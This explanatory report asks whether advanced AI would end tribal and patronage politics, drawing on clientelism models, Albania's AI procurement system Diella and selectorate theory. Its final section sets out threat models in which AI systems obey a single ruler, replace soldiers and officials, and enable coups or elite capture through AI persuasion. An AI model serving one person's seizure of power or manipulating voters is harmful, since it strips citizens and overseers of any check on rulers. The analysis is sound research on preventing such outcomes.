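# Would advanced AI produce a politics unlike tribal or patronage-based competition?

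## What are tribal and patronage-based politics, and what would count as different?

Political competition is the contest for control of a government and of what it can give or withhold. Over much of history, people have picked a side either because it was their own group or because it would do something for them in return for their support. Political scientists usually contrast both with a third pattern, in which parties offer policies that treat everyone on the same terms. If machines took over most of the work that people now do, some writers on artificial intelligence expect a new political order, while others expect the old loyalties and bargains to continue.

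"Advanced AI" here means AI that can do most economic, administrative and military work at least as well as people. This definition leaves open who owns the machines, who gives them orders and whether people still vote. All three kinds of work matter to politics because rulers have generally needed taxes from workers, obedience from clerks and force from soldiers, and each group could ask for something in return.

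### Tribal politics

The older meaning of "tribal" comes from anthropology, and its standard case is the Nuer, cattle herders of what is now South Sudan. In *The Nuer of the Southern Sudan*, Evans-Pritchard (1940) described how about 300,000 of them kept a political order without a government. He defined a Nuer tribe by two obligations: members think they ought to settle disputes with one another by arbitration and to combine against outsiders. If a man killed a fellow tribesman, the killer's kin could end the matter by handing over cattle, traditionally forty to fifty head. A ritual specialist, the leopard-skin chief, mediated but could neither judge the case nor enforce a settlement. If the dead man came from another tribe, nobody offered or asked for compensation, and the only redress was war.

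The same logic held at each smaller scale. A tribe divided into sections, those into smaller sections, and the smallest sections into villages. The group a man belonged to depended on who was on the other side. Two villages might feud with each other but stand together against a neighbouring section, and in theory, though less reliably in practice, all the sections would join against another tribe. Anthropologists call this kind of kinship system a segmentary lineage. AnthroBase's *Segmentary lineage* defines it as a system in which the descendants of brothers ally against the descendants of cousins, cousins against second cousins, and all of them against non-kin.

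Many anthropologists have since given up the word "tribe", for reasons Sneath (2016) explains in *Tribe*. Scholars had applied it to a few hundred Araweté in the Amazon and to millions of Yoruba in West Africa, who have a long history of rival city-states, and no definition could cover both. Nineteenth-century theorists had used it to rank some peoples below "civilisation". Colonial officials wanted units to govern through, and some of their tribes began as mistakes. In the 1850s, for example, the explorer Richard Burton recorded three tribes in East Africa, the Sukuma, the Nyamwezi and the Takama, unaware that his interpreters were giving him words for people to the north, the west and the south. Even the kinship model has problems. Evans-Pritchard himself estimated that people of Dinka descent, whose ancestors were neighbours the Nuer raided, made up at least half of most Nuer tribes, and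 later critics doubted that any society runs its important affairs through neatly repeating descent groups.

APIC's *Talking about "Tribe"* (1997), a background paper for the American public, also objects that English speakers call the Zulu a tribe but not French Canadians, whom the Zulu outnumber. It explains that African leaders who warn against "tribalism" mean the pursuit of political advantage through ethnic discrimination, a modern practice that is not peculiar to Africa. This report uses "tribal politics" in a similar sense, to mean competition in which people support a side because it is their group, whether the group is kin, ethnic, religious or partisan. The term describes a way of competing and implies nothing about how advanced a people is.

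Political scientists apply the idea mostly to party supporters. In *Political Partisanship as a Social Identity*, Huddy and Bankert (2017) give two accounts of why people stick with a party. In the instrumental account, a voter keeps a running tally of how well the party has governed and how close its policies are to what she wants, and leaves when the tally turns bad. In the expressive account, the party is part of who she is. She joined because people like her belong to it, feels its defeats as her own, and will find reasons to defend it. Huddy and Bankert compare her to a sports fan who turns up even when the team is sure to lose.

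Both accounts have evidence behind them. Huddy and Bankert cite a survey in which 41% of partisans said that winning elections did more to get them involved than policy or ideology, while 35% put policy first, a modest gap. The persistence of party loyalty is better evidence for the expressive account. Bankert's *From Rational Choice to Partisan Identity* reports that among White Southerners in the United States who opposed government support for minorities, the partisan majority took almost three decades after the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to move from the Democrats to the Republicans. The figures are aggregates, so inattention to party platforms and the replacement of one generation by the next may each account for part of the lag.

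The strength of the attachment also varies by country. When researchers asked people whether they say "we" rather than "they" about their party, 80% of Dutch and 65% of Swedish respondents answered "never". In Britain, where the question used an agree-disagree scale, only 25% strongly disagreed. *What Is It Like To Be a Partisan?* (2023) describes the people the identity account leaves out, who feel close to a party but still call it "they".

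### Clientelism, patronage and programmatic politics

Clientelism means giving a person or group a benefit on condition of political support. In *Clientelism*, Trantidis (2025) uses the political scientist Susan Stokes's formula, in which the patron asks, "did you (will you) support me?" Patronage is clientelism in which the benefits are things officeholders control, such as public jobs, contracts and permits, though Trantidis, like many scholars, uses the two words interchangeably. A local intermediary, called a broker, often delivers the benefits and checks that clients give their support in return.

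Clients need not be poor, and they can offer more than a vote. Trantidis imagines a media owner who gives a presidential candidate weeks of favourable coverage and then wins a state contract. He argues that such clients matter more than a voter who is paid for her vote, because no party has enough jobs and contracts to buy a majority. A party does better to give them to people who will donate, campaign and organise, and to court everyone else by ordinary means.

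Programmatic politics is competition over policies whose benefits follow published rules and do not depend on how the recipient voted. Kitschelt (2012), in *Clientelism and Partisan Competition*, contrasts voting for public policy in this way with clientelism, in which voters trade their votes for targeted goods.

Suppose a party promises to pave the main road through a poor region because its published plan puts the worst roads first. It wins and paves the road, which everyone can use however they voted, so this is programmatic politics. The new district chief then practises patronage by hiring a clerk because the man voted for the party and got his cousins to do the same. The chief would dismiss him if he changed sides. The chief gives another clerk's post to a man of his own ethnic group, without knowing or caring how he voted. This is in-group favouritism, which belongs to tribal politics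 and involves no bargain.

These cases differ in the condition attached to the benefit, not in the benefit itself. A road becomes patronage when an official chooses which village gets it based on which village delivered its votes. In an intermediate case, a minister paves roads in a marginal district and hopes for gratitude. Political scientists call this pork-barrel politics, and Trantidis distinguishes it from clientelism because nobody has made a deal. In *Counting Heads*, Chandra (2007) draws the line between passing a law and carrying it out. In her example, legislators court farmers by enacting a subsidy for all of them. If each farmer must first get a certificate of eligibility from a politician, and the politician promises certificates to those who back him, the subsidy becomes patronage even though the law is unchanged.

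### Why the two patterns often come together

The political scientist Kanchan Chandra studied four ethnic parties in India, above all the Bahujan Samaj Party, which appeals to the country's lowest castes. She calls India a patronage-democracy, meaning a system with competitive elections in which the state dominates the supply of jobs and services and elected officials have wide discretion over who gets them. Chandra wanted to explain why voters in such places expect politicians to favour their own ethnic group, a pattern scholars had long noticed.

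Chandra's explanation starts from self-interest. Where the state controls most of the good jobs, voters have reason to trade their votes for jobs and services, but a candidate gains almost nothing from a single vote. Voters therefore do better as a bloc. Chandra likens joining one to buying a lottery ticket. Only a few members will get the job or the hospital bed, but each has better odds than a voter on her own, and those who miss out can hope for a turn later. Candidates benefit too, because when they give one member a job, the others see that they look after people like them, so a single job can win many votes.

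So far the bloc could be a street, a trade or a social class. Chandra argues that it becomes ethnic because voters have so little information. A politician can't openly promise hospital beds to his supporters, because the promise would be indefensible and probably illegal. He can only hint, so voters have to judge him and his rivals by their past favours, which they infer from news of appointments, rumour and seeing who works in government offices. A name, a face or an accent usually gives some clue to a person's ethnic group, but it seldom reveals their income or occupation, and never which school they attended. Chandra quotes a Zambian newspaper column which complained that in some organisations almost every name, from the manager to the office orderly, came from one region. She remarks that these people might all have been at school together, but the columnist had no way to tell.

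Politicians know how voters will interpret their favours, so they help their own group, which strengthens voters' expectation that they will. Chandra's *Why Ethnic Parties Succeed*, the earlier book from which the chapter comes, describes the result as an ethnic head count. Voters count members of their own group among a party's personnel and then in the electorate, and they back the party only if the group is large enough to bring it victory or at least influence. The groups can also shift. "Yoruba" includes Oyo, Ijebu, Egba and Ekiti, each of which contains smaller groups, and politicians have good reason to promote whichever level gives them the most useful numbers. Evans-Pritchard described similar nesting among the Nuer.

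Chandra built this theory from Indian material, and she concedes that no cross-national data measure patronage-democracy reliably. Shared culture and existing ethnic networks may well play a part too, but she claims the pattern would arise without them. Her account matters for the question about AI because it differs from the identity account of partisanship on what would happen if the favours stopped. If people back their group mainly because membership is their best clue to who will get the jobs, then open records and impartial officials should weaken tribal politics along with patronage. If they back it because it is part of who they are, tribal politics could long outlast patronage. Chandra leaves some room for the second possibility, since she thinks voters also draw status from seeing one of their own in office.

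### Four tests for a new kind of order

Democracies already mix all three kinds of politics. Kitschelt and Kselman (2014) observe that some parties make clientelist and programmatic appeals at once, and Cendales, Guerrero-Sierra and Mora (2025), in *The Price of Poverty*, point out that parties of the elite often buy votes while also providing public goods, in rich countries as well as poor ones. Chandra notes that some large American cities once came close to being patronage-democracies, though the country as a whole was not one. Still, more clientelist effort tends to go with less programmatic effort. When Kitschelt reduced several measures of how parties seek support to a few underlying dimensions, the two fell at opposite ends of the same dimension (with loadings of 0.84 and −0.81). Trantidis finds clientelism in every political system, including dictatorships, though this is partly because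 the definition is broad enough to include a donor who trades campaign money for a favourable law.

Politics already takes so many forms that people could easily mistake an old form that uses new technology for a new form. The following sections apply four tests, and the table gives the familiar answers to each.

| Test | Tribal politics | Patronage-based politics | Programmatic politics |
|---|---|---|---|
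| Who competes? | Kin, ethnic, religious or partisan groups | Patrons with their brokers and clients | Parties with rival policies |
| What do people exchange for support? | Loyalty, for status and the group's success | Votes, money or campaign work, for jobs, contracts and permits | Votes, for policies that apply to all on the same terms |
| How many supporters does a ruler need? | Enough of the group, with any allies, to outnumber or outfight the rest | Enough clients to win office and hold it | Usually a majority, or the largest share, of those who vote |
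| Why do people accept the result? | The ruler is one of their own | They have a share, or hope for one later | The winners followed known rules and can lose next time |

A party of people who had lost their work to AI would introduce a new cleavage, meaning a lasting social division around which parties organise, but it would still be a group of people competing for power. Who competes would be different if AI systems sought power themselves, or if most people stopped competing because nothing they did could affect the outcome.

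The test of exchange is whether benefits come with political conditions. Replacing public jobs with a monthly payment changes little if an official can stop the payment when the recipient joins an opposition march. Politics would break with patronage if nobody could attach such conditions or, in a much darker way, if rulers no longer wanted anything that ordinary people could give. Whether anyone would remove the conditions depends on why politicians and clients keep clientelism going.

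Selectorate theory, a body of work on how leaders stay in power, starts from the idea that a ruler who needs many supporters has to treat many people well. Rulers have stayed in power with small coalitions before, but they all still needed clerks and soldiers. Advanced AI might make it possible to rule without them.

Whether people accept a government depends on its legitimacy, meaning their belief that it has a right to rule. They have based that belief on descent, religion, elections and good results, among other things. If people obeyed a government because an AI advised or ran it, that might be a new basis for legitimacy or another case of one of these.

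AI could make politics less tribal and less patronage-based without creating a new kind of politics. If it pushed a country towards published rules and impartial administration, the result would be more programmatic politics, which many voters already know. That would be a large change, and for people who now need a patron to get a hospital bed, it might be the change that matters most. But a new kind of political order would have to produce a result on at least one of the four tests that no existing mixture of tribal, patronage-based and programmatic politics produces.

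## What keeps patronage going, and would AI in government remove it?

Courts don't enforce clientelist bargains. A party can't sue a voter who takes its groceries and then votes for its rival, and a voter can't sue a candidate who promises her son a job and forgets him after the election. Each side therefore needs some other reason to trust the other. AI could change several of those reasons, probably strengthening some and weakening others.

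### How the bargain holds together

Susan Stokes's *Perverse Accountability* (2005), a study of party machines in Argentina, treats the exchange of gifts for votes as a repeated game. If the party and the voter dealt with each other only once, the voter would do best to take the gift and vote as she pleased, so the party would offer nothing. If they meet again at every election, the party can threaten to stop the gifts, but the threat works only if somebody has a fair chance of finding out how she voted.

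A simplified version of the model shows how much depends on that chance. Suppose the party gives the voter a benefit worth $b$ in each round, and supporting a party she would not otherwise choose costs her $c$. The party catches her with probability $p$ if she cheats, and then gives her nothing ever again. She values each round at a fraction $\delta$ of the one before. She keeps her side of the bargain if

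$$b \ge c\left(1+\frac{1-\delta}{\delta p}\right)$$

With $\delta$ at 0.9 and a one-in-ten chance of detection, the benefit has to be worth about 2.1 times what her support costs her. If the chance rises to one in two, 1.2 times is enough. If it falls to one in a hundred, the benefit has to be worth twelve times the cost, which few parties could afford for many voters. These numbers are illustrative, and the model ignores parties that punish the wrong person.

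Party headquarters can't watch people this closely, so it relies on brokers, who live among the clients and know who has lost a job and who has started talking to the other side. *Brokers, Voters, and Clientelism* (Stokes et al., 2013) points out that leaders have trouble monitoring brokers, just as brokers have trouble monitoring voters. Leaders can't easily see whether a broker spent the party's money on voters or on himself. They judge him by how many people he can turn out, so he recruits people who already like the party, because they are the cheapest to win over. In surveys from Argentina, Venezuela, Mexico and India, the benefits went heavily to loyal supporters, although gifts to undecided voters should have won more votes. The party therefore loses both the money brokers pocket and the money they spend on supporters it already had.

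The client also has to worry about whether the patron will keep his promise. In *The Political Economy of Clientelism*, Robinson and Verdier (2013) ask why patrons so often reward supporters with public jobs, when cash would be simpler and the job may produce little of value. A patron can give a job to one person and not to her neighbour, and he can take it back. If the job pays better than her alternatives and a rival would give it to someone else, she also has her own reason to want the patron to win. He therefore has less need to check that she votes for him than if he had given her a bag of groceries. In their model, clientelism is most attractive where inequality is high and productivity is low.

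Philip Keefer argues in *Clientelism, Credibility, and the Policy Choices of Young Democracies* (2007) that many politicians don't simply promise better government because voters would not believe them. A promise to improve every school wins votes only if voters expect the party to keep it, and a new party has no record to show them. Its candidates can still make believable promises to the few people who know them personally, and those people can bring their own followers. So the candidates offer jobs and local building projects. Keefer found that younger democracies had more corruption and lower secondary-school enrolment than older ones, but spent more on public investment and government workers. That fits his theory, though young democracies differ from old ones in many other ways.

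### How patronage shrank before

The secret ballot, which Britain introduced in 1872, made votes harder to check. In the United States, parties had printed their own ballots, often on coloured paper, so that a party worker could see which one a voter put in the box. Massachusetts adopted an official secret ballot statewide in 1888, and most states had one by 1896. Some of the clearest evidence comes from Chile, which made its ballot effectively secret in 1958. *Land and Power* (Baland and Robinson, 2008) found that right-wing parties did better where many farm workers depended on landlords before the reform, but not afterwards.

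Under the secret ballot, parties could still see whether someone voted. In *Turnout and Rural Corruption* (1981), Cox and Kousser studied newspaper reports from New York and found that after the reform, party workers shifted from buying votes to paying the other side's supporters to stay home.

Larger electorates raised the cost of buying votes. Britain's Reform Act of 1867 roughly doubled the electorate of England and Wales, to about two million, and the Act of 1884 took the United Kingdom's above five million. Stokes and colleagues argue that party leaders came to see their brokers as a waste of money once they could reach so many voters more cheaply with a national programme. Parliament capped candidates' spending in 1883. Declared spending fell from about £1.7 million at the 1880 election to about £1.0 million in 1885, although the number of voters had nearly doubled.

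The United States limited patronage by restricting the jobs politicians could hand out. In 1881 Charles Guiteau, who believed the Republicans owed him a diplomatic post, shot President James Garfield. The Pendleton Act of January 1883 required competitive examinations for about a tenth of federal jobs and protected the people in them from dismissal for refusing to do party work. That share passed 40% by about 1900 and reached roughly 80% by 1930. Outgoing presidents were responsible for much of the increase, because extending the rules protected their appointees. City machines lasted longer. Chicago's Democrats were still handing out city jobs when federal court orders restricted political firing in 1972 and political hiring in 1983.

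Trantidis finds clientelism even in rich democracies and denies that institutional reform can root it out, so he would not count this history as an escape from it. The secret ballot hides a vote, but a patron can easily see a donation, an endorsement or a month of campaign work. Rising incomes make small gifts less tempting, which is why vote-buying survives mainly in poor places, but they do much less to reduce the appeal of a government contract. After the Pendleton Act stopped parties from demanding a share of federal workers' salaries, party managers turned to corporations for the money, which supports his argument.

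He also explains why reform is hard even for politicians who want it. If one party stops rewarding its activists and donors while its rival continues, it loses their help and probably the election, and its own members may desert it. Each party therefore keeps rewarding its supporters and avoids laws that would reduce the favours it can hand out. But Barbara Geddes's *Politician's Dilemma* (1994) found that Latin American legislatures tended to pass civil service reform when the main parties had similar amounts of patronage, so that neither would lose much more than the other. The Republicans who voted for the Pendleton Act had just done badly in the midterm elections and feared that the Democrats would soon control the jobs. Reform has come when it suited the politicians giving up patronage, and there is little reason to expect AI in government to be an exception.

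### What AI would do to watching, brokers and promises

AI makes it easier to monitor people. A broker at a rally has to recognise and remember faces, while cameras and software could do this for a whole city. Transitions' *Albania's AI Turn* describes a similar project in Albania, a "Smart City" surveillance system involving the company Presight AI. Prime Minister Edi Rama formally approved the project in February 2025 at a meeting with the president of the United Arab Emirates. Its stated purpose is to prevent crime, but a system that can track criminals can also track demonstrators. In the formula above, better surveillance raises $p$, so a patron can get the same support for less. AI might also infer how people voted from their other behaviour. These guesses would not always have to be right, but a party that often punished loyal clients by mistake would give them less reason to stay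 loyal.

Others can use the same tools to monitor patrons. *AI in Public Procurement in Albania* (Brojka, 2026) lists several examples, including Alice, which Brazil's federal comptroller developed to detect procurement fraud, and a warning system for suspicious tenders that academics and citizens built in Spain. Such monitoring helps whoever has the data and is free to act on it. That may favor patrons in government unless auditors, courts and journalists have the same data and freedom.

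Brokers could also lose business because many people need them only to deal with a difficult state bureaucracy. An AI assistant that knows which form to fill in and which office to chase would give the same help without asking for a vote in return. But a party could deploy its own AI agents, one for every voter. Unlike human brokers, these agents would record every favour, take no cut and never defect to a rival party. If Stokes and colleagues are right that British parties gave up on brokers partly because large electorates made them too expensive, then cheap artificial brokers would remove one of the main reasons patronage declined. The law might work better against these agents than it did against human brokers, because software that makes ten million offers is likely to leave records, while a person can make an offer with a nod.

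AI could also reduce what parties need from their clients. If software can canvass, write leaflets and organise volunteers, a party would owe less to its activists after the election. It would still want money and friendly coverage, so it would still need Trantidis's big clients, and AI companies might become big clients too.

The effect on credibility is harder to judge. Voters can check a benefit that software pays automatically under a published rule more easily than a promise made in a speech, and a new party might win trust by setting one up. But a government could still break its promise by rewriting the rule. Under Robinson and Verdier's model, clientelism should weaken as advanced AI raises productivity, but it should strengthen if AI also raises inequality, which it could. Patronage jobs could also survive the automation of their work, because patrons have often created jobs that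 involve little work.

### Albania's AI minister

Albania has made the boldest attempt so far to take discretion away from officials. In September 2025, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that an AI system called Diella would make every decision on public tenders and keep them "100% corruption-free", according to the Irish news site The Journal. Diella had started that January as a chatbot on e-Albania, the state's online service portal, and by September it had helped issue 36,600 documents and provided nearly 1,000 services. The National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción termina envuelta* (Pérez, 2026).

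Fourteen months later Diella had apparently not decided a single tender. In November 2026 Rama said the government was ready to start building the new procurement system, and the official summary of the event, the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, promised that humans would still make the decisions. Around September the economy minister had given autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement, according to the same agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*. In an earlier speech, published by the Albanian Government Council of Ministers, Rama had already reduced Diella's promised role from taking every decision to preparing them. He said Diella would supply the information, a commission would take the final decision, and anyone who wished could review the process by hand.

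Albania's Constitutional Court has since denied that Diella is a minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament had asked it to strike down parts of two presidential decrees from September 2025, which they said created a new ministerial structure and gave Rama a responsibility with no basis in law. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. According to the text in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për 'ministren virtuale' Diella* (2026), the judges held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. They also found that the provisions affected only the prime minister and set no general rules, so the court could not review them as the opposition wanted. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) reports that the full reasoning describes Diella as an instrument for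 processing procurement data, with no legal capacity of its own. Under the ruling, the people who use Diella hold the power and answer for the result. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

The agency that built it, AKSHI, is under investigation for corruption. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors moved against eight people on 16 December 2025, including the agency's director and deputy director. The case covers 19 procurement procedures with a combined ceiling of about €59 million. Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania's Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026) reported that prosecutors allege that officials and two businessmen chose the winners in advance, inflated the prices, and used threats and violence to make competitors withdraw their complaints. The authorities had classified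 some of the contracts as state secrets. A court approved the seizure of more than €40 million in assets, but an appeals court later overturned part of what prosecutors had requested.

Prosecutors have not proved any of this in court. By mid-August 2026 they had charged the two AKSHI heads but not indicted them, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders. The case is also mainly about money, and it would count as clientelism only if the favoured firms gave political support in return, which the charges do not cover.

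Albanian procurement had already changed a good deal without AI. Rama says that purchases negotiated directly with a supplier, without prior notice, fell from 31% of procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the last full year. If these government figures are roughly right, ordinary rules and online tendering had ended most open favouritism before Diella existed. The AKSHI allegations suggest that some of it moved into the tenders themselves, since officials can run a tender after choosing the winner.

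### Does the discretion go to whoever configures the system?

Diella's planned tasks only partly support a common argument against automated government, that it hands officials' discretion to the people who set up the software. The system is to assemble each bidder's file from more than 40 public registers, and the Media and Information Agency's *Albania records positive progress in Public Procurement* presents this as the end of officials' power to tamper with the papers. If this works, an official can no longer lose a rival firm's tax certificate, and nobody else gains that power.

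Before any bids are compared, someone decides what to buy, sets the highest acceptable price, writes a technical description that many firms or only one can meet, and decides whether the contract is secret. The prosecutors' claims of inflated prices and prearranged winners in the AKSHI case concern this stage, and a machine that compared the bids fairly afterwards would still pick the prearranged firm. Diella is also supposed to help with specifications and price ceilings, so much depends on who instructs it. An official working group led by AKSHI approved terms for the use of AI in procurement, according to European Movement Albania, a civil society organisation. AlgorithmWatch's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* notes that the government had not published how the software would work. Purchasing has also moved from the ministries to a single central operator, so auditors have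 fewer places to watch, but anyone who captures the operator has far more contracts to sell.

An AI trained on past contract awards can repeat old favouritism without anyone intending it. Brojka warns that such a system would learn to select the firms that corruption had favoured, and would make their next contracts look legitimate.

In June 2025 Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw reported on Smart Check, a program Amsterdam had built to select welfare applications for closer investigation. An early version wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than Dutch ones. The developers changed the weights on the training data, and the gap nearly closed. When the city tried the new version on live applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often, and the city abandoned the project. A technical adjustment had changed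 who faced investigation without any caseworker changing their mind about anyone, which supports the critics. But the city found the problem because it could measure the program's errors group by group, and few governments have ever examined their caseworkers' decisions so closely.

People with no official role can gain this kind of power too. Police in Nepal say an organised network broke into the state's online bidding system, read confidential bids and altered some while tenders were still open (People's Review, *CIB uncovers coordinated hacking of public procurement system*). The bidding system was not AI, but an AI system that drew on the same records would have the same weakness.

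So the critics are largely right about where discretion goes, but the people who receive it can't use it in all the old ways. Whoever configures a system can favour a region or a type of company, but can't easily use it to give a particular supporter's relative a job and take it back if the supporter changes sides. Automation should therefore reduce the small favours that tie individual voters to a party more than the large ones that Trantidis thinks matter most, because a single contract specification can still be worth millions to one client. Small favours would return wherever an official could overrule the software for a particular applicant. Albania's commission will make the final decision, which is reasonable because someone has to be accountable for it, but the same power would let its members do favours.

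## Would rulers still need supporters?

Patrons reward clients because they need something from them. A party machine needed votes, and the presidential candidate Trantidis describes needed friendly coverage. Advanced AI could do much of the work that rulers now need other people to do, so it might change how many people a ruler has to please. Selectorate theory predicts the effects of such a change.

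### How the number of supporters shapes what they get

Selectorate theory describes every political system with two numbers. S is the size of the selectorate, meaning everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. W is the size of the winning coalition, the part of the selectorate whose support the leader needs to stay in power. In a mass democracy, S is the size of the electorate, and W depends on the voting rules. In a one-party state, S might be the number of party members, and W the size of a small group of powerful people.

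*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) assumes that leaders want above all to stay in office, and that they keep any revenue they don't have to spend on staying there. A leader can win support with public goods, such as clean water or the rule of law, which benefit everyone, or with private goods, such as patronage jobs and contracts, which she can give to one person and refuse to another. Their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*, expands the theory.

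Suppose a ruler has 1,000 units to spend, and spending them all on a public good gives each person a benefit of 2. If he instead divides the money equally among his supporters, they prefer the private payment when there are fewer than 500 of them. A group of 100 would get 10 each, but a group of 600 would get only 1.67 each, so a ruler with 600 supporters does better to provide the public good.

These are the most he could pay, and a ruler with a small coalition can usually pay much less. A challenger can offer a supporter a share of the whole treasury for helping him into office. Once he is there, though, he will choose a coalition to suit himself, and her chance of a place in it is only W/S. The smaller that fraction, the more she risks by deserting. If the ruler pays only in private goods, the least he can spend and still keep his coalition is

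$$m=\frac{(1-\delta)R}{1-\delta W/S}$$

where $R$ is his revenue and $\delta$ is how much people value the next round compared with this one, as in the earlier model of vote-buying. This is a simplified version of the authors' own condition. A ruler who relies on public goods has no such advantage, because a deserter goes on drinking the clean water whoever is in power. He has to match a challenger who offers to spend everything.

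The table applies this to the example, with $\delta$ at 0.9.

| Supporters the ruler needs (W) | People he could choose them from (S) | What he spends | What each supporter gets | What everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 2,000 | 1,000, on the public good | 2 | 2 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 105, on private payments | 1.05 | 0 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 100, on private payments | 20 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 182, on private payments | 36 | 0 |
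| 0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |

If AI cut the number of supporters a ruler needs (W) from 100 to 5, the ruler's total spending on them would hardly change, but each remaining supporter would get about twenty times as much. Patronage would be richer and reach fewer people. The five could demand still more if only ten people in the country could do their jobs, because a supporter who deserted would then have an even chance of a place under the next ruler. If W fell to zero, patronage would end because the ruler would have no clients, and he would give people things only if he wanted to.

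The ruler gains most by cutting his supporters from 600 to 100, which saves him almost nine-tenths of his revenue. Even the 100 who remain are worse off than they were among the 600. So if these assumptions are roughly right, an elected leader would be more tempted than a dictator by a technology that lets rulers do without people, because a dictator already keeps most of what he collects.

Arena and Nicoletti (2014), in *Selectorate theory, the democratic peace, and public goods provision*, find that the theory's core assumptions don't clearly imply that leaders with broad coalitions will provide public goods. Such leaders may be more likely to provide club goods, which a group shares and outsiders can't use, such as a good school for one ethnic group. A fairly large W could therefore coexist with tribal politics. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?* questions whether S and W mean much in dictatorships,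 where formal rules for choosing a leader are often absent or ignored. W is therefore hardest to identify in the cases where it is smallest.

### Soldiers and officials who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states do much of what they do for their citizens because rulers need workers, clerks and soldiers. A dictator also needs his inner circle, whose members can abandon or overthrow him if they are unhappy, as *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out.

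Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a paper from Forethought, which researches the arrival of advanced AI. They argue that a ruler would no longer have to win anyone over if AI systems did all this work and obeyed only him. Strikes and civil disobedience might fail too, because machines could replace the strikers. The paper argues that this could happen even in an established democracy, where coups have been rare.

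They don't expect AI systems to be loyal to a leader by default. Armies and governments would be under pressure to use systems that follow the law. But a head of state could use his legal authority over the army to insist that the systems put his orders first, and a war or other emergency could cut scrutiny short. The danger also depends on AI becoming far more capable than it was when they wrote, and on governments giving it control of the institutions that hold force. They recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and let no single person direct enough of it to seize power.

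They also want AI systems to follow the law. An army of machines that refused illegal orders would limit a ruler much as reluctant soldiers do now, but without pay or promotion. The ruler would still be constrained even if W, the number of supporters he needs, fell to zero. Selectorate theory doesn't account for this possibility because it assumes that leaders answer only to people who want something in return.

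The allies who help someone seize power with AI would have reason to worry because, as Forethought points out, he could later replace even his closest supporters. They would have no way to hold him to a promise not to. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, describe the same fear in ordinary dictatorships. Leaders want smaller coalitions. Members who are sure of their places would often welcome a purge, since it leaves more for each of them, but members who are unsure tend to oppose it. In the table, a supporter in a coalition of 100 gets 1.05. If the ruler keeps only five people, chosen at random, she has a one-in-twenty chance of getting 20. That is worth 1.0 on average, less than she gets now, even ignoring whatever happens to the ninety-five who are dropped.

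Leaders therefore purge by surprise. In July 1979, six days after becoming president of Iraq, Saddam Hussein gathered the leading figures of his government and announced that he had discovered a plot, which was probably fictional. He read out the names of 68 supposed plotters one at a time, and each had to leave the room, some under armed guard. Those he had not named cheered, and the regime later executed 22 of the 68.

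Generals and senior officials might therefore be among the strongest opponents of putting automated forces under one person's command. But a government can automate one department at a time and present each step as modernisation, so the generals and officials might not recognise this as a purge until it was nearly over.

Some rulers already do without helpers because they fear them. The political scientist Scott Gehlbach describes an "Idi Amin Principle", after the Ugandan dictator, who had no regular right-hand man in eight years of rule. A weak ruler would have to share so much to keep an able deputy from staging a coup that he does better alone. An AI deputy with no ambitions would help him without that risk. This suggests AI might most help insecure and incompetent dictators, whose regimes now lack capable people.

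### Elections that decide less

A ruler might still need votes but be less limited by them than before. Hadshar made this argument in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025. She doesn't expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. In her scenario, small groups within the parties still choose the candidates, but they increasingly rely on AI systems run by large technology companies, and these systems favour candidates the companies like. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best state benefits wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer. A few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment, and influence public opinion, including on whether AI systems deserve rights.

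Voters in this scenario still have some power. Candidates must promise more than their rivals to win a majority, and if the benefits go to everyone on the same terms, the result is programmatic politics. The winning coalition (W) for elected offices is as large as ever, but the important decisions have moved to a smaller group. That group has a much smaller W, and voters can't remove its members.

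Hadshar thinks this could happen without a coup because checks on power developed over centuries and work at human speed. Judges and journalists might have to use AI to keep up with events, and whoever built it could influence what they noticed. But she thinks AI tools could also help large numbers of people coordinate, which might make majorities more powerful than ever.

Leaders could also reduce what they need to offer voters by changing what voters want. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models elites who need public support for their policies and can pay to shift opinion. When AI makes persuasion cheaper, the public becomes divided faster in a country with a single elite. With two rival elites, the one with the majority pulls opinion towards consensus, while the one that is behind may prefer division. The mathematical model shows that W can stay large while the cost of satisfying it falls,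 but its results matter only to the extent that AI persuasion works on people who know that someone is using it.

### Who the new essential supporters might be

W would probably stay above zero for a long time, because AI systems need chips, electricity and repairs. In the interview with Qureshi, Hadshar named AI companies, firms in the chip supply chain and the governments that host them as the likely new powers. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) discusses who could restrain the first project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term close in meaning to advanced AI. If a company owned the project, the company's government could take it over by force. Other countries could threaten war or withhold parts that chip factories need. A ruler who relied on AI would have to stay on good terms with anyone who could do these things.

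How much supporters could demand from a ruler would depend on how easily he could replace them. Engineers who maintain the AI systems could demand a great deal if there were only ten of them, but very little if there were thousands. Once AI could do the maintenance, a ruler would pay an engineer no more than the AI would cost. Owners of chip factories and power stations might keep their bargaining power for longer, because a rival factory takes years to build, however capable its designer.

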